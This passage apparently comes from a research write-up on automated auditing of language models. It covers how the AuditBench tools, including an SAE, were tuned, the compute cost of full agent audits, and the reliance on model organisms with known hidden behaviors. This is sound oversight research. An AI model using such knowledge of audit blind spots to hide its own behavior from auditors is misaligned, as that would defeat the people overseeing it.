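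Capable agents can now do much of this work, but people still have to adapt the tools for them. Sheshadri and colleagues had to tune the filters for both AuditBench tools, and they judged the designs by testing the tools' output because full audits took too much compute. For the SAE alone, they compared eleven cutoffs on 12 models. Doing this with 16 full runs per model would have taken about 53 million agent tokens. The output tests relied on knowing each model's hidden behavior. An auditor of a new model doesn't know that, so they would have to tune the tools on model organisms and hope the settings also work on the new model.
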